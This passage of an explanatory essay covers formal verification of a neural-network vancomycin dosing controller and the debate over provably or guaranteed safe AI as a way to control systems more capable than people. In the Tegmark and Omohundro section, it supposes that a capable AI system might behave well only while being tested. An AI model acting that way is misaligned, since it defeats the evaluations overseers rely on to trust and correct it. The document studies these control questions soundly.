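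Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without a proof it can check, so an error in Marabou or in the translation between the programs could also invalidate the theorem.

The proof also does not show that the network treats patients well. A controller that gave everyone almost no vancomycin would satisfy the safety condition. Sirman and colleagues used a simple rule to generate about 2,400 decisions for 50 simulated patients and trained their network on 80% of them. They did not evaluate its performance because they only wanted to show that the method works. An assurance case for a hospital would need separate evidence that patients recover.

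### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want to extend this kind of proof to the most powerful AI systems. They argue that proof is the only reliable way to control AI that is more capable than people. Their strongest argument is that no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. Tests can't give this protection, because a capable system may behave well only while it is being tested. People also don't need to trust or understand the AI that finds a proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it. Where a network is too complicated to verify, they hope that AI tools will extract what it has learned into ordinary code and prove that code safe.

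In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a broader plan with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a checkable guarantee. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty. In the vancomycin study, the equations for the body are the world model, the concentration limit is the specification, and Marabou and Rocq together are the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues value separating the three parts partly because outsiders can then inspect and challenge assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden in a training set.

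Andrew Dickson replied in 2024, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs about the physical world can cover only rough approximations of it. The harms that people most want to rule out are often the hardest to model. To prove that an AI system will never help to make a dangerous virus, for instance, researchers would need a model that predicts what a new genetic sequence does in a human body. Even a good model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson adds that a buyer cannot confirm a guarantee about a physical machine just by checking the proof, because someone must also inspect the machine to see that it matches the description.

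Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered in 2025 that the guarantees were always meant to be relative to a model, and that a useful model only needs to cover the domain in question. This is a reasonable defence for drug dosing or an electricity grid, where a few measured quantities determine whether the system is safe. It is weaker for a general-purpose assistant, whose users may ask about anything. Bensalem and colleagues, who fall between the two sides, doubt that existing methods can deliver provable guarantees for systems with learned components, but they still aim for rigorous statistical guarantees.

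Machine-written proofs have since weakened Dickson's argument that AI would not greatly help formal verification until too late. AI systems now write long proofs that conventional checkers accept, as in the formalisation of 89 algorithms by Sadalski and colleagues. Sirman and colleagues say that the time needed to find and prove the right condition is an obstacle to industrial use, and automating the proofs would reduce that time. Regulators may also accept proofs written by an unverified AI system. EASA's 2026 paper says that AI tools may not need separate approval if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

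If proofs took less work, engineers could also assume less. A new proof might cover every patient volume from 35 to 70 litres instead of just one. But the dose would then have to be safe at 35 litres, so a patient with a volume of 70 litres could receive at most half of what would be safe for them, and the infection might survive. To avoid that, the hospital would have to measure each patient's volume more accurately. Engineers also cannot widen the range of a quantity that is missing from their equations. The one-volume model has no term for drug that passes into other tissues and later returns to the blood, so a proof about that model cannot account for it.
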